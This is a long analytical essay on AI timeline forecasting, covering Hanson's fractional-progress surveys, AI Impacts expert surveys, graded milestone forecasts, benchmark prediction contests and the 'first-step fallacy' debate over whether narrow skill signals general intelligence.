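Hanson wanted people to judge each field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, because otherwise they could redefine it to fit whatever had gone well since.

### Two surveys with very different answers

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applied the formula to the answers Hanson collected from about 15 experts and got a median of 372 years from 2020. An answer of 5% given in 2012 produces the same figure, because it implies 380 more years, eight of which had passed by 2020.

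AI Impacts had also put Hanson's question to machine learning researchers in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Respondents named the area they had worked in longest and said how long they had been in it. They then estimated how far the area had come since they started, as a fraction of the distance from where it was then to where software would have roughly human-level abilities at its tasks. They also said whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time in the area.

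AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 answers, dropping those that put progress at 100% or more. The median time to human level was 36 years from 2020, a tenth of the figure from Hanson's survey. The result depended heavily on how long people had been in their subfield.

| Time in subfield | Answers | Median years left from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 107 | 36 |
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 |
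| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 |

Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years' experience, which explains a good part of the gap but not all of it. The figure of 142 is still well short of 372, and it comes from only eight people.

The two surveys also covered different subfields. Hanson's included analogical reasoning and knowledge representation. Nobody named these in the 2016 survey, to which AI Impacts invited only authors from two machine learning conferences. Timing may matter too, because Hanson collected his first answers shortly before AlexNet's result in the 2012 ImageNet contest. He also collected them in conversation, and *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace 2015) suggests that he may somehow inspire modesty or agreement in the people he talks to, since their answers match his own.

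Veterans may imply later dates than newcomers because progress sped up, so that a veteran's average includes slower years from before the newcomer started. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 67% of respondents saw faster progress in the second half of their career and only 10% in the first half. The median career was only six years, though, so most of them were comparing two short, recent periods. AI Impacts also considers the possibility that newcomers overrate the progress they have seen.

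The formula may produce some of the difference. Someone with 20 years of experience whose answer implies human level 142 years after 2020 must have answered about 12% in 2016, while someone with five years of experience whose answer implies 24 years must have answered about 15%. Those fractions are close, although one covers four times as many years as the other. If people tend to say "ten or fifteen percent" whatever period they have in mind, the formula will give earlier dates for people with shorter careers. Real acceleration in progress would produce much the same pattern, so the survey can't distinguish between the two explanations.

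### What the extrapolation assumes

The formula needs a distance that people can measure, and the answers give reason to doubt that they can. Rossi put constraint reasoning at 10%, but Kautz and another expert, Boi Faltings, said that programs for the closely related problem of constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions) had passed human level twenty years earlier. On language, Cardie's answer was twice Kautz's. The 2016 answers have a similar oddity. People who named machine learning as a whole implied human level in 32 years, and people who named one part of it implied 44. The whole should not arrive before its parts. (AI Impacts' counts for these two groups add up to more than 107, so the comparison may contain an error.)

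It also assumes that progress is linear, and this assumption matters much more. Suppose instead that the distance covered doubles every four years. A field at 5% then reaches 100% after

$$4\log_2\frac{100}{5}\approx 17\text{ years},$$

instead of 380. With a doubling every ten years it takes 43. The same answer about the past is therefore compatible with human level within one career or after many generations.

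Hanson has some evidence against the fast version. If the distance covered doubled every four years, a field now at 5% was at 0.9% ten years ago, so more than four-fifths of its progress came in the last decade. An expert should notice that, and experts in 2012 reported no acceleration. But Grace points out that people may change scales between the two questions. Someone used to steady percentage growth may not think of it as acceleration.

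To get from subfields to AI in general, AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. Hanson's table gives 80 years if the fastest unfinished subfield is enough, but over 3,980 years if every subfield has to finish. Grace suggests that researchers may expect a few fast-growing subfields to produce the full range of human skills, which would explain why they gave much earlier dates when asked directly.

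Finally, a necessary subfield may not exist yet, in which case nobody can report on its progress and every estimate is too early. AI researchers still disagree about what remains to be done. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a small October 2026 poll by the publication Cybernews, in which 52.4% of 103 researchers thought that artificial general intelligence still required a fundamental discovery, while 22.3% thought it already existed.

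### The compute objection and Hanson's defence

Critics of the 372-year figure have asked what "current rates of progress" would require. Computing power for AI research had grown roughly a thousandfold in the twenty years that Hanson's first experts looked back on. If the next 372 years are to resemble those twenty, computing power has to grow by

$$1000^{372/20}\approx 10^{56}.$$

That is vastly more than the evolution of the human brain could have used. Since evolution produced human intelligence, the critics conclude that the last 90% of the distance must take far less than nine times as long as the first 10%.

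The argument depends on compute being the main obstacle, so someone who thinks researchers wouldn't know how to build human-level AI even with unlimited computers can reject it. But it does show a weakness in measuring progress in calendar years. If compute grows a thousandfold every twenty years, it would grow about 250,000-fold in the 36 years implied by the 2016 survey. The compute used in the largest training runs had already grown by more than that in the roughly five years between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero.

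*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes a more general objection to Hanson's use of past eras of economic growth to predict the next one. It argues that science advances by finding mechanisms, and that a future period's resemblance to the past is not in itself a reason to expect the same outcome. This objection also applies to the fractional method, which does not explain what moves a field from 5% to 10%.

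Hanson defended his approach in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He accepted that researchers who are asked directly tend to say 40 or 50 years, but thought they were answering in a "far" mode, in which people trust simple theories and neglect messy details. He thought that asking them about twenty years of work on a particular problem puts them in a "near" mode, in which they remember everything that hasn't worked. He also noted that researchers give much later dates for machines taking people's jobs than for machines doing every task, though the two should nearly coincide.

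The 2016 survey gives Hanson some support. Grace and colleagues found that seniority did not predict the dates people gave when asked directly about high-level machine intelligence. If veterans know about obstacles that newcomers have missed, that knowledge appeared only when they were asked about their own subfields, as Hanson's theory would predict. The same result would be expected if veterans have no such knowledge and the formula created the difference. The April 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that experts have no track record of predicting general AI, so there are no past results to show which kind of question works better.

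Hanson argued that innovation consists mostly of many small steps rather than sudden breakthroughs. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives, for example, rose fairly smoothly, and a few famous papers account for only a small part of all citations. He granted that AlphaGo was a jump, but said it was no larger than others in seventy years of computing and that earlier AI booms had also produced impressive demonstrations. He still expected human-level AI to take at least a century.

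His one condition was that the future must be in "a similar regime", with similar problems, tools, people and incentives. This is reasonable, but it makes the forecast depend on noticing when the regime changes, and his own survey had begun to show a change. Nobody reported acceleration in 2012. All four people who reported it answered in 2014 or later, and three of them dated it to the last few years. Two others, Meese and Rossi, saw their fields slowing down, so the evidence was mixed. Even so, a forecaster in 2016 had reason to give recent years more weight. If half of Kautz's 10% for language had come in the last five years, for instance, the recent rate would have been 1% a year, leaving 90 years to go instead of 180.

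### The subfields by 2026

The linear forecasts did worst on language. At Cardie's rate of 1% a year, language processing would have been 33% of the way to human level in 2026, and at Kautz's rate, 15%. GPT-3 could already do several language tasks by 2020, though models went on failing at common sense for some years. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, describes SimpleBench, a set of questions such as how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan after three minutes. Good high-school students get about 75%, and OpenAI's o1 got about half that, but by March 2026 the first models were roughly at human level. One test can't show that machines have matched people at everything involved in language, but it is very hard to describe the field of 2026 as only 15% or 33% of the way there.

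Mitchell's estimate of 5% for analogical reasoning has probably proved too low as well, though the evidence for this is weaker. A critic of Hanson's method gave an OpenAI language model ten letter-string puzzles of the kind Mitchell had studied, and it got nine right. Such puzzles are a small part of analogical reasoning, and the model's training text may have included similar ones.

In September 2014, Meese's answer implied that vision would take another 380 years to reach human level. Five months later, a program first beat the practised annotator's error rate on ImageNet. The estimate may not be as wrong as it looks, because Meese studies early visual processing in humans and may have meant how well scientists understand human sight rather than how well machines recognise objects.

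Progress in robotic grasping is harder to score. Extended in a straight line, Dollar's answer implied less than 0.6 percentage points of further progress between 2014 and 2026, but he had also noticed acceleration, so a straight line doesn't fairly represent his view. The critic who tried the letter puzzles thought that robots had clearly progressed much further than that and might be near human level in simulation. But success in simulation may not carry over to real objects, and the critic's impression is no more precise than Dollar's original answer.

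The assumption that language processing would keep its old pace was wrong, but the experts may have judged its past progress correctly. The subfield may have covered only 10 or 20% of the distance to human level in the twenty years before Cardie and Kautz answered, and then sped up enormously. None of the dates for human-level AI as a whole has been proved wrong either, because the earliest, from people with under ten years in their subfield, is 2044. A defender of the long estimates can still argue that the median subfield is slow, even though language turned out to be fast.

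That defence is weaker if the subfields aren't separate. A language model can also write explanations and tutor students, which were two of the slowest subfields in Hanson's table, so an advance in one subfield may move several at once. Hanson remained unconvinced about language models. In a later article, written when GPT-3 was in the news, he guessed that emulations of human brains were slightly more likely to reach human level first. AI researchers, by contrast, now expect high-level machine intelligence sooner than they did. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that their combined forecast for an even chance of it went from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in one from late 2024, although both forecasts come from the direct question that Hanson distrusts.

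Asking the same people again would test the linear assumption without waiting for any field to reach human level. If progress is linear, an expert who said 10% of the way was covered in 1996–2016 should say 13% for 1996–2022. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the fractional question with the same three levels, so the answers of researchers who took part in both surveys could be compared this way.

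## How forecasts of specific milestones have turned out

Nobody can check forecasts of human-level AI yet, but many of the researchers who made them also predicted when AI would reach narrower milestones, and some of those dates have passed. If the researchers were right about the milestones, that might be a reason to trust their longer-term forecasts. AI Impacts has the largest collection of both kinds of forecast, from surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

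### Who answered, and how AI Impacts combined the answers

In 2016, Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences, NIPS and ICML, and 352 replied. The 2022 survey went to authors from the same two conferences. In 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts wrote to authors from six venues, about 20,000 people each time. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio reports that 10% replied, and 1,580 were left after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

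Response rates were 10–21%, so the people who replied may differ from those who didn't. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the invitations were vague about the topic and respondents were paid, both of which should reduce the difference. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia were less likely to reply and expected advanced AI sooner, so the combined dates may be slightly too late. The 2024 survey probably also includes too few of the researchers who work on the most advanced systems, because leading AI companies now publish less at these venues.

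The 2016 survey had 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay, and the 2023 survey had 39. A milestone counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. The forecasts are harder to grade because a milestone can meet this definition before anyone achieves it. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts asked each person about only a few milestones. In 2023 each person got four, so each milestone received about 250 estimates.

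Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone. The other half gave its probability by three fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. Either way, each person supplied three points, and AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) through them to get that person's probability $F_i(t)$ for every year $t$. It then averaged the curves of all $N$ people:

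$$F(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i(t).$$

The headline date is the year in which the panel's average probability, $F(t)$, reaches 50%. Suppose one expert gives a milestone a 90% chance of happening by 2040 and two others give it 30%. The average is 50%, so the headline date is 2040, although two of the three experts think the milestone will probably take longer.

Two ways of asking when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive produce different dates, although they should produce the same one. In 2023, people who were given probabilities and asked for years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while people who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away (Grace, Sandkühler et al., *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). AI Impacts combines the two groups, so its headline date is partly a compromise between the two question formats.

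### Every task and every occupation

The difference between HLMI and full automation of labour is even larger. HLMI is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labour is reached when machines could be built to meet the same standard in every occupation. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They concern what is feasible, not what people adopt.

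An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecast dates for these two milestones should therefore be close together, or the date for automating every occupation should come first. Instead, researchers in every survey have put the automation of every occupation decades after the automation of every task.

| Survey | People in the sample | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation | Gap |
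|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(Some accounts of the same surveys give dates a year or two different.)

AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap is unlikely to come from differences between the people who answered them. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues don't know what causes it. It may come from the order of the questions. Before giving a date for full automation, people estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to go. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate may well give a later date. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption,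 but that difference seems unlikely to account for a gap of more than half a century.

A forecaster who quotes only one of these dates is choosing between 2042 and 2098, usually without saying so. The gap between the answers to the two questions is also a reason to doubt that most respondents had a settled view.

### Alexander's grading in 2023

The milestones are a better test because people can check them. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Scott Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 forecasts with what had happened by June 2023. Judges helped him assess some of the milestones.

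The 2016 panel's forecasts looked remarkably accurate. Its median forecast for AI writing a decent high-school history essay was 2023, the same year Alexander gave for the achievement. Its forecast for AI winning at top-level poker was 2019, the year the AI system Pluribus did so. By his count, the panel's dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six, so it had no consistent bias. The only result far outside its expectations was that AI had not beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, which the panel had been 90% sure would happen by the time of Alexander's review.

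His table gives a slightly different count, though the record is still respectable. Six milestones came earlier than forecast, two came on time, and eight were late or overdue, one of them by only half a year.

The 2022 panel answered the same questions and did much worse. Nine milestones arrived before its median dates and none arrived after. The panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early, which Alexander describes as falling outside the 90% confidence interval. Some had happened before the survey. For example, the panel expected AI to win at poker in 2027, eight years after Pluribus did, and to write simple sorting programs in 2025, four years after the date Alexander gives.

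The order in which the panel expected the milestones was also barely related to the order in which they arrived. Alexander puts the correlation at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The panel expected AI to reach the Angry Birds milestone first, but AI had still not reached it.

The two panels' results differ partly because of when he graded them. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so by June 2023 milestones could have arrived early, as nine did, but none could have been late. A fairer test is to count the milestones that arrived before the year by which the panel gave them a 10% chance of arriving. If its probabilities were right, about 10% of the 32 milestones, or three, should do so, and fewer than that within a year of the survey, but eight did.

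But the eight were not independent. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a few months after the survey, achieved five of the nine early milestones by itself, including answering factual questions and explaining its moves in a game. The panel had expected these to take between four and ten years. Getting all five wrong is closer to one large mistake about language models than to five separate mistakes. Three of the other four had been achieved before the survey, so researchers got those wrong because they hadn't kept up with the news rather than because they predicted badly.

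Alexander also grades two milestones inconsistently, transcribing speech as well as a person and reconstructing a scene from video. He counts both as achieved in his table for 2016 but as still open in his table for 2022. If they were still open, only four of the 2016 panel's milestones came early instead of six.

### A fixed distance from the present

Alexander suggests that similar experts did well in 2016 and badly in 2022 because many of them were choosing a number of years that sounded right for the difficulty of the task, instead of predicting a date. In his account, they chose about three years for an easy task, five to ten for one of medium difficulty and fifty for a hard one. He compares this with Platt's Law, a joke among forecasters that transformative AI is always about thirty years away.

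Someone who always predicts that a milestone is six years away will forecast 2022 if asked in 2016, and 2028 if asked in 2022. If the milestone arrives in 2023, the person will seem to have forecast well in 2016 and badly in 2022, even though their knowledge didn't change in between.

The hypothesis can be checked by comparing the dates in the two surveys, which were six years apart. People who believed in a particular date would keep it unless they learned something new, while people who always said a milestone was the same number of years away would move its date six years later. The median move over the 32 milestones was three years later, halfway between. The mean was only about one year later because three dates moved much earlier: publishable theorems by 29 years, the Putnam mathematics competition by 24 and a bestselling novel by 14.

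Naming a fixed distance can be reasonable, though. Suppose a milestone has the same chance $h$ of arriving each year, however long people have already waited. An even chance within six years means

$$(1-h)^6=0.5,\qquad h\approx 0.11.$$

If a breakthrough has an 11% chance of arriving each year, the median wait is about six years, and it is still about six years if the breakthrough hasn't arrived after the first six. Someone who repeats the same forecast may therefore think the breakthrough is as unpredictable as before. This reasoning doesn't justify a forecast of 2027 for something that happened in 2019, and it fits a sudden discovery better than a field in which scores rise steadily.

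The later surveys don't fit well with the idea that researchers always place milestones the same number of years away. Between 2022 and 2023, the milestone dates moved one year earlier on average, when they should have moved one year later if the distance were fixed. The HLMI date moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023. By the end of 2024, HLMI was forecast to be 18 years away instead of 45. Researchers seem to change how far away they place milestones after a large enough surprise, which in this case was probably ChatGPT.

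### Asking the same researchers again

The 2016 and 2022 panels consisted mostly of different people, so a change in the average could come from who replied. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, avoided this problem by contacting all 352 of the 2016 respondents again in late 2019. They could match 49 respondents to their 2016 answers.

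In little more than three years, these 49 people moved their date for an even chance of HLMI from 2062, their 2016 forecast, to 2076. The group is so small that the change could easily be due to chance. A separate group of 296 researchers gave 2060 for a slightly easier target, machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

That larger group gave earlier dates than the 2016 panel for 13 of 18 milestones, including the Putnam competition (29 years earlier) and a bestselling novel (25 years earlier). These differences are stronger evidence of optimism than they appear, because Zhang and colleagues used a stricter criterion. Their respondents predicted when somebody would achieve a milestone and make it public, whereas the 2016 respondents predicted when it would become feasible.

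Researchers moved their forecasts for several milestones decades earlier but barely changed their forecast for human-level AI. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the dates individuals gave for milestones and the dates they gave for human-level AI. A person who expected a machine to write a bestseller soon didn't necessarily expect human-level AI soon, which makes it harder to justify inferring one from the other.

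Their analysis also shows that a forecast's grade can depend on how the individual answers are combined. They took the median across respondents of each of the two numbers that define a person's probability curve, which reduces the influence of extreme answers compared with averaging everyone's probabilities. For the 2016 survey, this method gives mid-2021 for poker, so Pluribus was two years early, whereas by Alexander's figures it was exactly on time. For Atari games, their method gives late 2033, compared with Alexander's median of 2026.

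### Seven milestones in late 2026

More than three years have passed since Alexander's grading, and several more forecast dates have gone by. The table gives his median forecasts for seven milestones and their current status.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | No well-known win, and little effort |
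| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | Disputed since AlphaStar in 2019 |
| Beat the best Go players after about 50,000 games of training | 2024 | 2032 | Apparently untested |
| Beat people at all Atari games without game-specific knowledge | 2026 | 2027 | Met in 2020 on the usual 57 games |
| Fold laundry as well as people | 2021 | 2027 | Shown in demonstrations, but not at human speed and quality |
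| Match the top entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | Very probably met in 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | Partly met, and hard to judge |

The two mathematical milestones are the clearest errors in the 2016 forecasts. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates in North America. The best human score was 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, so the model's training data might have included solutions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large lead. The 2016 forecast for the Putnam was about 25 years too late, and the 2022 forecast was two years too late.

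The forecast about theorems is harder to grade. By early 2026, AI systems had helped settle several open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But the survey's full wording requires a system to prove such theorems routinely and without help, and to think of the theorems itself. Journals can take years to review a difficult proof, so confirmation that a system has met this standard will come late. Even so, the forecast date of 2066 looks decades too late.

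The overdue milestones are mostly games and physical work. A missed date could mean that the task was harder than researchers thought, or that nobody with enough money tried. Both are probably true of Angry Birds. A program has to predict how a pile of blocks will fall, which is difficult, and the yearly competition for Angry Birds programs has attracted far fewer resources than DeepMind spent on Go. Since the survey concerns what a top laboratory could do within a year if it wanted to, the lack of a successful program doesn't prove that the forecast was wrong.

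Learning Go from about 50,000 games, roughly what a professional plays in a lifetime, is also better marked "untested" than "failed", because laboratories had little reason to return to Go once their systems had beaten the best players. The milestone would test whether machines can learn from as little practice as people do, which AlphaGo's victories did not show.

Physical Intelligence in 2024 and Figure in 2025 both showed robots folding clothes. Alexander summarizes the laundry milestone as folding "as well as the best humans", but the survey's original standard was the quality and speed of an ordinary clothing-store employee. A video of a robot folding towels isn't enough to show that it meets either standard unless somebody also times the robot and compares its results with a person's.

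### Who decides whether a milestone is met

AlphaStar is the best example of how hard it can be to judge whether a milestone has been met. The milestone was to beat the best human players. In 2019, AlphaStar's final version ranked in roughly the top 0.15% of players on the public server, which leaves about 150 of every 100,000 players at or above its level. DeepMind never arranged a formal series between that version and the world champion.

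The wording also required the program to play from a video of the screen, but AlphaStar received data about each unit in its camera view, so it didn't have to recognise units visually.

A strict judge would therefore say that the milestone was still unmet in late 2026, more than six years after the 2016 panel's date, and that the forecast was much too optimistic. A judge who cares about feasibility could argue that a laboratory whose program had reached the top 0.15% would have beaten the champion within another year if it had kept going. In that case, the milestone was feasible in 2019 and the forecast was too pessimistic by a year.

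Zhang and colleagues count the Atari milestone as met in March 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on the standard set of games, but Alexander marked it as unmet three years later. His summary refers to the best human players, whereas AI Impacts had asked about professional game testers, an easier standard. However, AI Impacts also asked about *all* Atari games, and the standard set has only 57, so a strict reader could agree with him.

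These disputes affect most of the grades above, since changing two or three verdicts would shift the balance between early and late forecasts in the 2016 panel's results. The 2016 forecasts for mathematics, however, are so far from 2026 that no choice of wording would close the gap.

### The AI 2025 forecasting survey

Benchmark scores have much less of this problem because they are usually public. In late 2024 and early 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people about what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the forecasts with the results.

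| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

(Three of the starting scores include OpenAI's o3 model, which arrived while the survey was open.)

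This is a good record for a year in which some scores doubled or tripled. The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The largest miss was on Cybench, partly because some people thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on hacking tests. The OSWorld result is harder to interpret because its makers changed most of its tasks in July.

The forecasters expected HLMI far sooner than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did, with half expecting it by 2030. Epoch AI compared how accurately that half and the rest had forecast the benchmarks. The group with short timelines had a mean score of −0.014 and the group with longer timelines had +0.059, on a leaderboard where scores run from about −6 to 2. Such a small difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

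People with short timelines had generally predicted higher benchmark scores than people with longer timelines, so the two groups disagreed somewhat, but the results didn't favour either. However, 90% of the respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so "longer timelines" here mostly means the 2030s. The survey can't show how well people who expect HLMI in 2100 would have done.

Forecasts of effects outside the laboratory were less accurate. The median forecast for the combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual rate was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI calculates that even with a correct one, the growth rates respondents had in mind would have led to about $19 billion at most. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important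 problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Forecasters were overconfident about revenue too. When they gave a range they were 80% sure of, it contained the true figure only 58% of the time, compared with 77% for FrontierMath and 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to build a longer record with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and forecasters with strong track records. Its repeated short-term questions should eventually show whose predictions deserve weight, though most of the panel's important forecasts are for 2030 or later.

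In the spring of 2026, the panel gave timelines for a scenario of rapid AI progress and judged how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Portfolio reports that the panel's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate is 10%. The median expert still expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI laboratories.

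The experts also disagree widely with one another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2025 question about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. The two groups can't both be well calibrated, but the question may not be resolved until 2040.

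LEAP settles vague questions by asking its panel later what happened, which can confuse readers. The average expert expects 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that the world most closely resembles a "rapid progress" scenario. An early version of the report presented this as a 23% probability of the scenario itself. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a correction made after a critic who writes as titotal pointed out the error. The two are very different, because an expert who is certain that exactly 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario will answer "23%" while also being certain that most of the panel will choose something else.

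### From accurate forecasts to timelines

A record of accurate short-term forecasts is useful for judging other short-term forecasts, but it is much weaker evidence about when general AI will arrive, because people who agree about next year's benchmark scores can disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Lifland expects general AI within years and Erdil within decades. Much of their disagreement is about whether benchmarks measure progress towards it, so Erdil could predict every score correctly and still have no reason to shorten his timeline.

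Experience at forecasting doesn't remove the problem. Alexander describes an analysis of the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users clearly beat a simple statistical rule on 56 questions about AI, though by less than on other subjects. Their skill at questions that resolve within months did not give them a stable view of one that might take decades. The community's date for a fairly weak form of general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3, rose again, and then dropped sharply in April 2022, when Google published results for a larger language model. Some users thought those results only confirmed what they already expected.

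Short-term results are informative about timelines only when people with different timelines make clearly different predictions about them. Revenue might have met this condition, since someone who thinks benchmark scores translate quickly into useful work should expect faster growth than someone who doesn't. In 2025, though, a group in which half the people expected HLMI by 2030 had a median revenue forecast of only half the actual figure. A sceptic of Erdil's kind, who expects high scores without much practical use, would have found the revenue harder to explain than the benchmark results.

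## Whether skill at one task is evidence of general ability

Lifland and Erdil can agree on every benchmark score and still disagree about whether general AI is close. Researchers have had versions of this argument since the 1950s. Someone builds a program that does one task impressively and calls it a first step towards a thinking machine, and a critic asks how they know it is.

### The first-step fallacy

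Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation, was one of the earliest critics. In 1958 he heard John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, propose a program with common sense that would deduce how to get to the airport. Bar-Hillel replied that the plan was enormously far from handling even this simple example, and that he doubted anyone had taken the first step towards doing so. He later called this kind of optimism the "first-step fallacy". Calling something a first step assumes that there is a last step and that the work is heading towards it.

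Early translation programs used dictionaries and grammar rules, and their output was rough but sometimes useful. In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation, pointed out that such a program could not translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for a toy box. The translator has to know that the box would not fit into a writing pen, so "pen" must mean a playpen, and a bigger dictionary would not help with that. He concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach. He was right that dictionary programs would not lead to it, but wrong that it was unattainable, because language models that learned from huge amounts of text instead of following hand-written rules now routinely translate sentences like this.

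The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus expanded Bar-Hillel's doubt into a case against the whole field. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) reviews ten years of AI research and argues that the promised results had not come because researchers had inherited an old assumption that a thinker can state all knowledge as explicit rules about separate facts. He traces this assumption to Plato and treats Leibniz as an early example of the optimism that goes with it. Leibniz claimed that he could reduce all thought to calculation with numbers if he had enough money and time.

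Dreyfus argued that people see a situation as a whole and already know what matters in it, partly because they have bodies and needs. A computer program of that period could work only if its designers had picked out the relevant facts beforehand. Success at a narrow task might therefore not be progress toward general ability. If the designers have done the hard part by picking out the facts, a better program for the same task is no closer to doing that itself.

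The slow progress that Dreyfus described is inconclusive. Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard computer scientist, wrote in the book's preface that Dreyfus took it as a sign of impenetrable barriers, when it could also be normal for very hard problems. Papert (1968), replying to Dreyfus's earlier writings in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, distinguishes his empirical claims from those he argued from first principles. The empirical claims have held up poorly, since machines now do many things that the programs of the 1960s could not. The argument from first principles is harder to apply to neural networks. Nobody writes down the rules they follow, but they still run on digital computers and mostly have no bodies.

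Melanie Mitchell, whom Hanson had asked about analogical reasoning, renewed the objection in the era of deep learning. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists four fallacies behind overconfident predictions, the first of which is treating progress on narrow tasks as progress towards general intelligence. People had described Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3 as steps towards something much bigger. Mitchell quotes Dreyfus's description of a field that believes it is "inching along a continuum", so that any improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Height is a valid measure of how close the monkey is to the moon, but it can't get there by climbing trees.

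The fallacy is easy to overstate. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, summarise Mitchell as saying that advances in narrow AI *may* not apply to general intelligence, which leaves open the possibility that they do. To conclude that general AI is far off, one needs a further premise about what is missing. Mitchell, like Dreyfus, thinks common sense is what is missing.

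### What chess skill shows in people and in machines

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) uses chess to argue that skill at one task can be poor evidence of general ability. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, researchers had learned how to build a chess program, but little of what they learned was useful beyond similar board games. It had seemed that a machine would need general abilities to play chess well and could use them elsewhere, because chess involves planning, evaluation, search and several kinds of learning, as the AI pioneer Allen Newell noted in 1973.

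A person's skill at one task is reasonable evidence of general ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have acquired the skill through a general capacity to learn that would also have worked for many other skills.

A machine can get the same skill in two other ways, which Chollet describes as buying it. One is to build the knowledge in. Engineers wrote Deep Blue's evaluation function by hand, for example, so the intelligence involved was theirs. Chollet compares such a program to a sheet of paper with a proof written on it, and considers it no more intelligent than the paper.

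The other way is to use a very large amount of training data. Chollet asks the reader to imagine a program with a table of situations, each stored with a good response. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar entry and copies its response. It learns, in that more entries improve its play, and it can handle situations slightly different from those in the table. With unlimited examples it could master any video game, but however many entries it had for one game, it would not learn a different game any faster.

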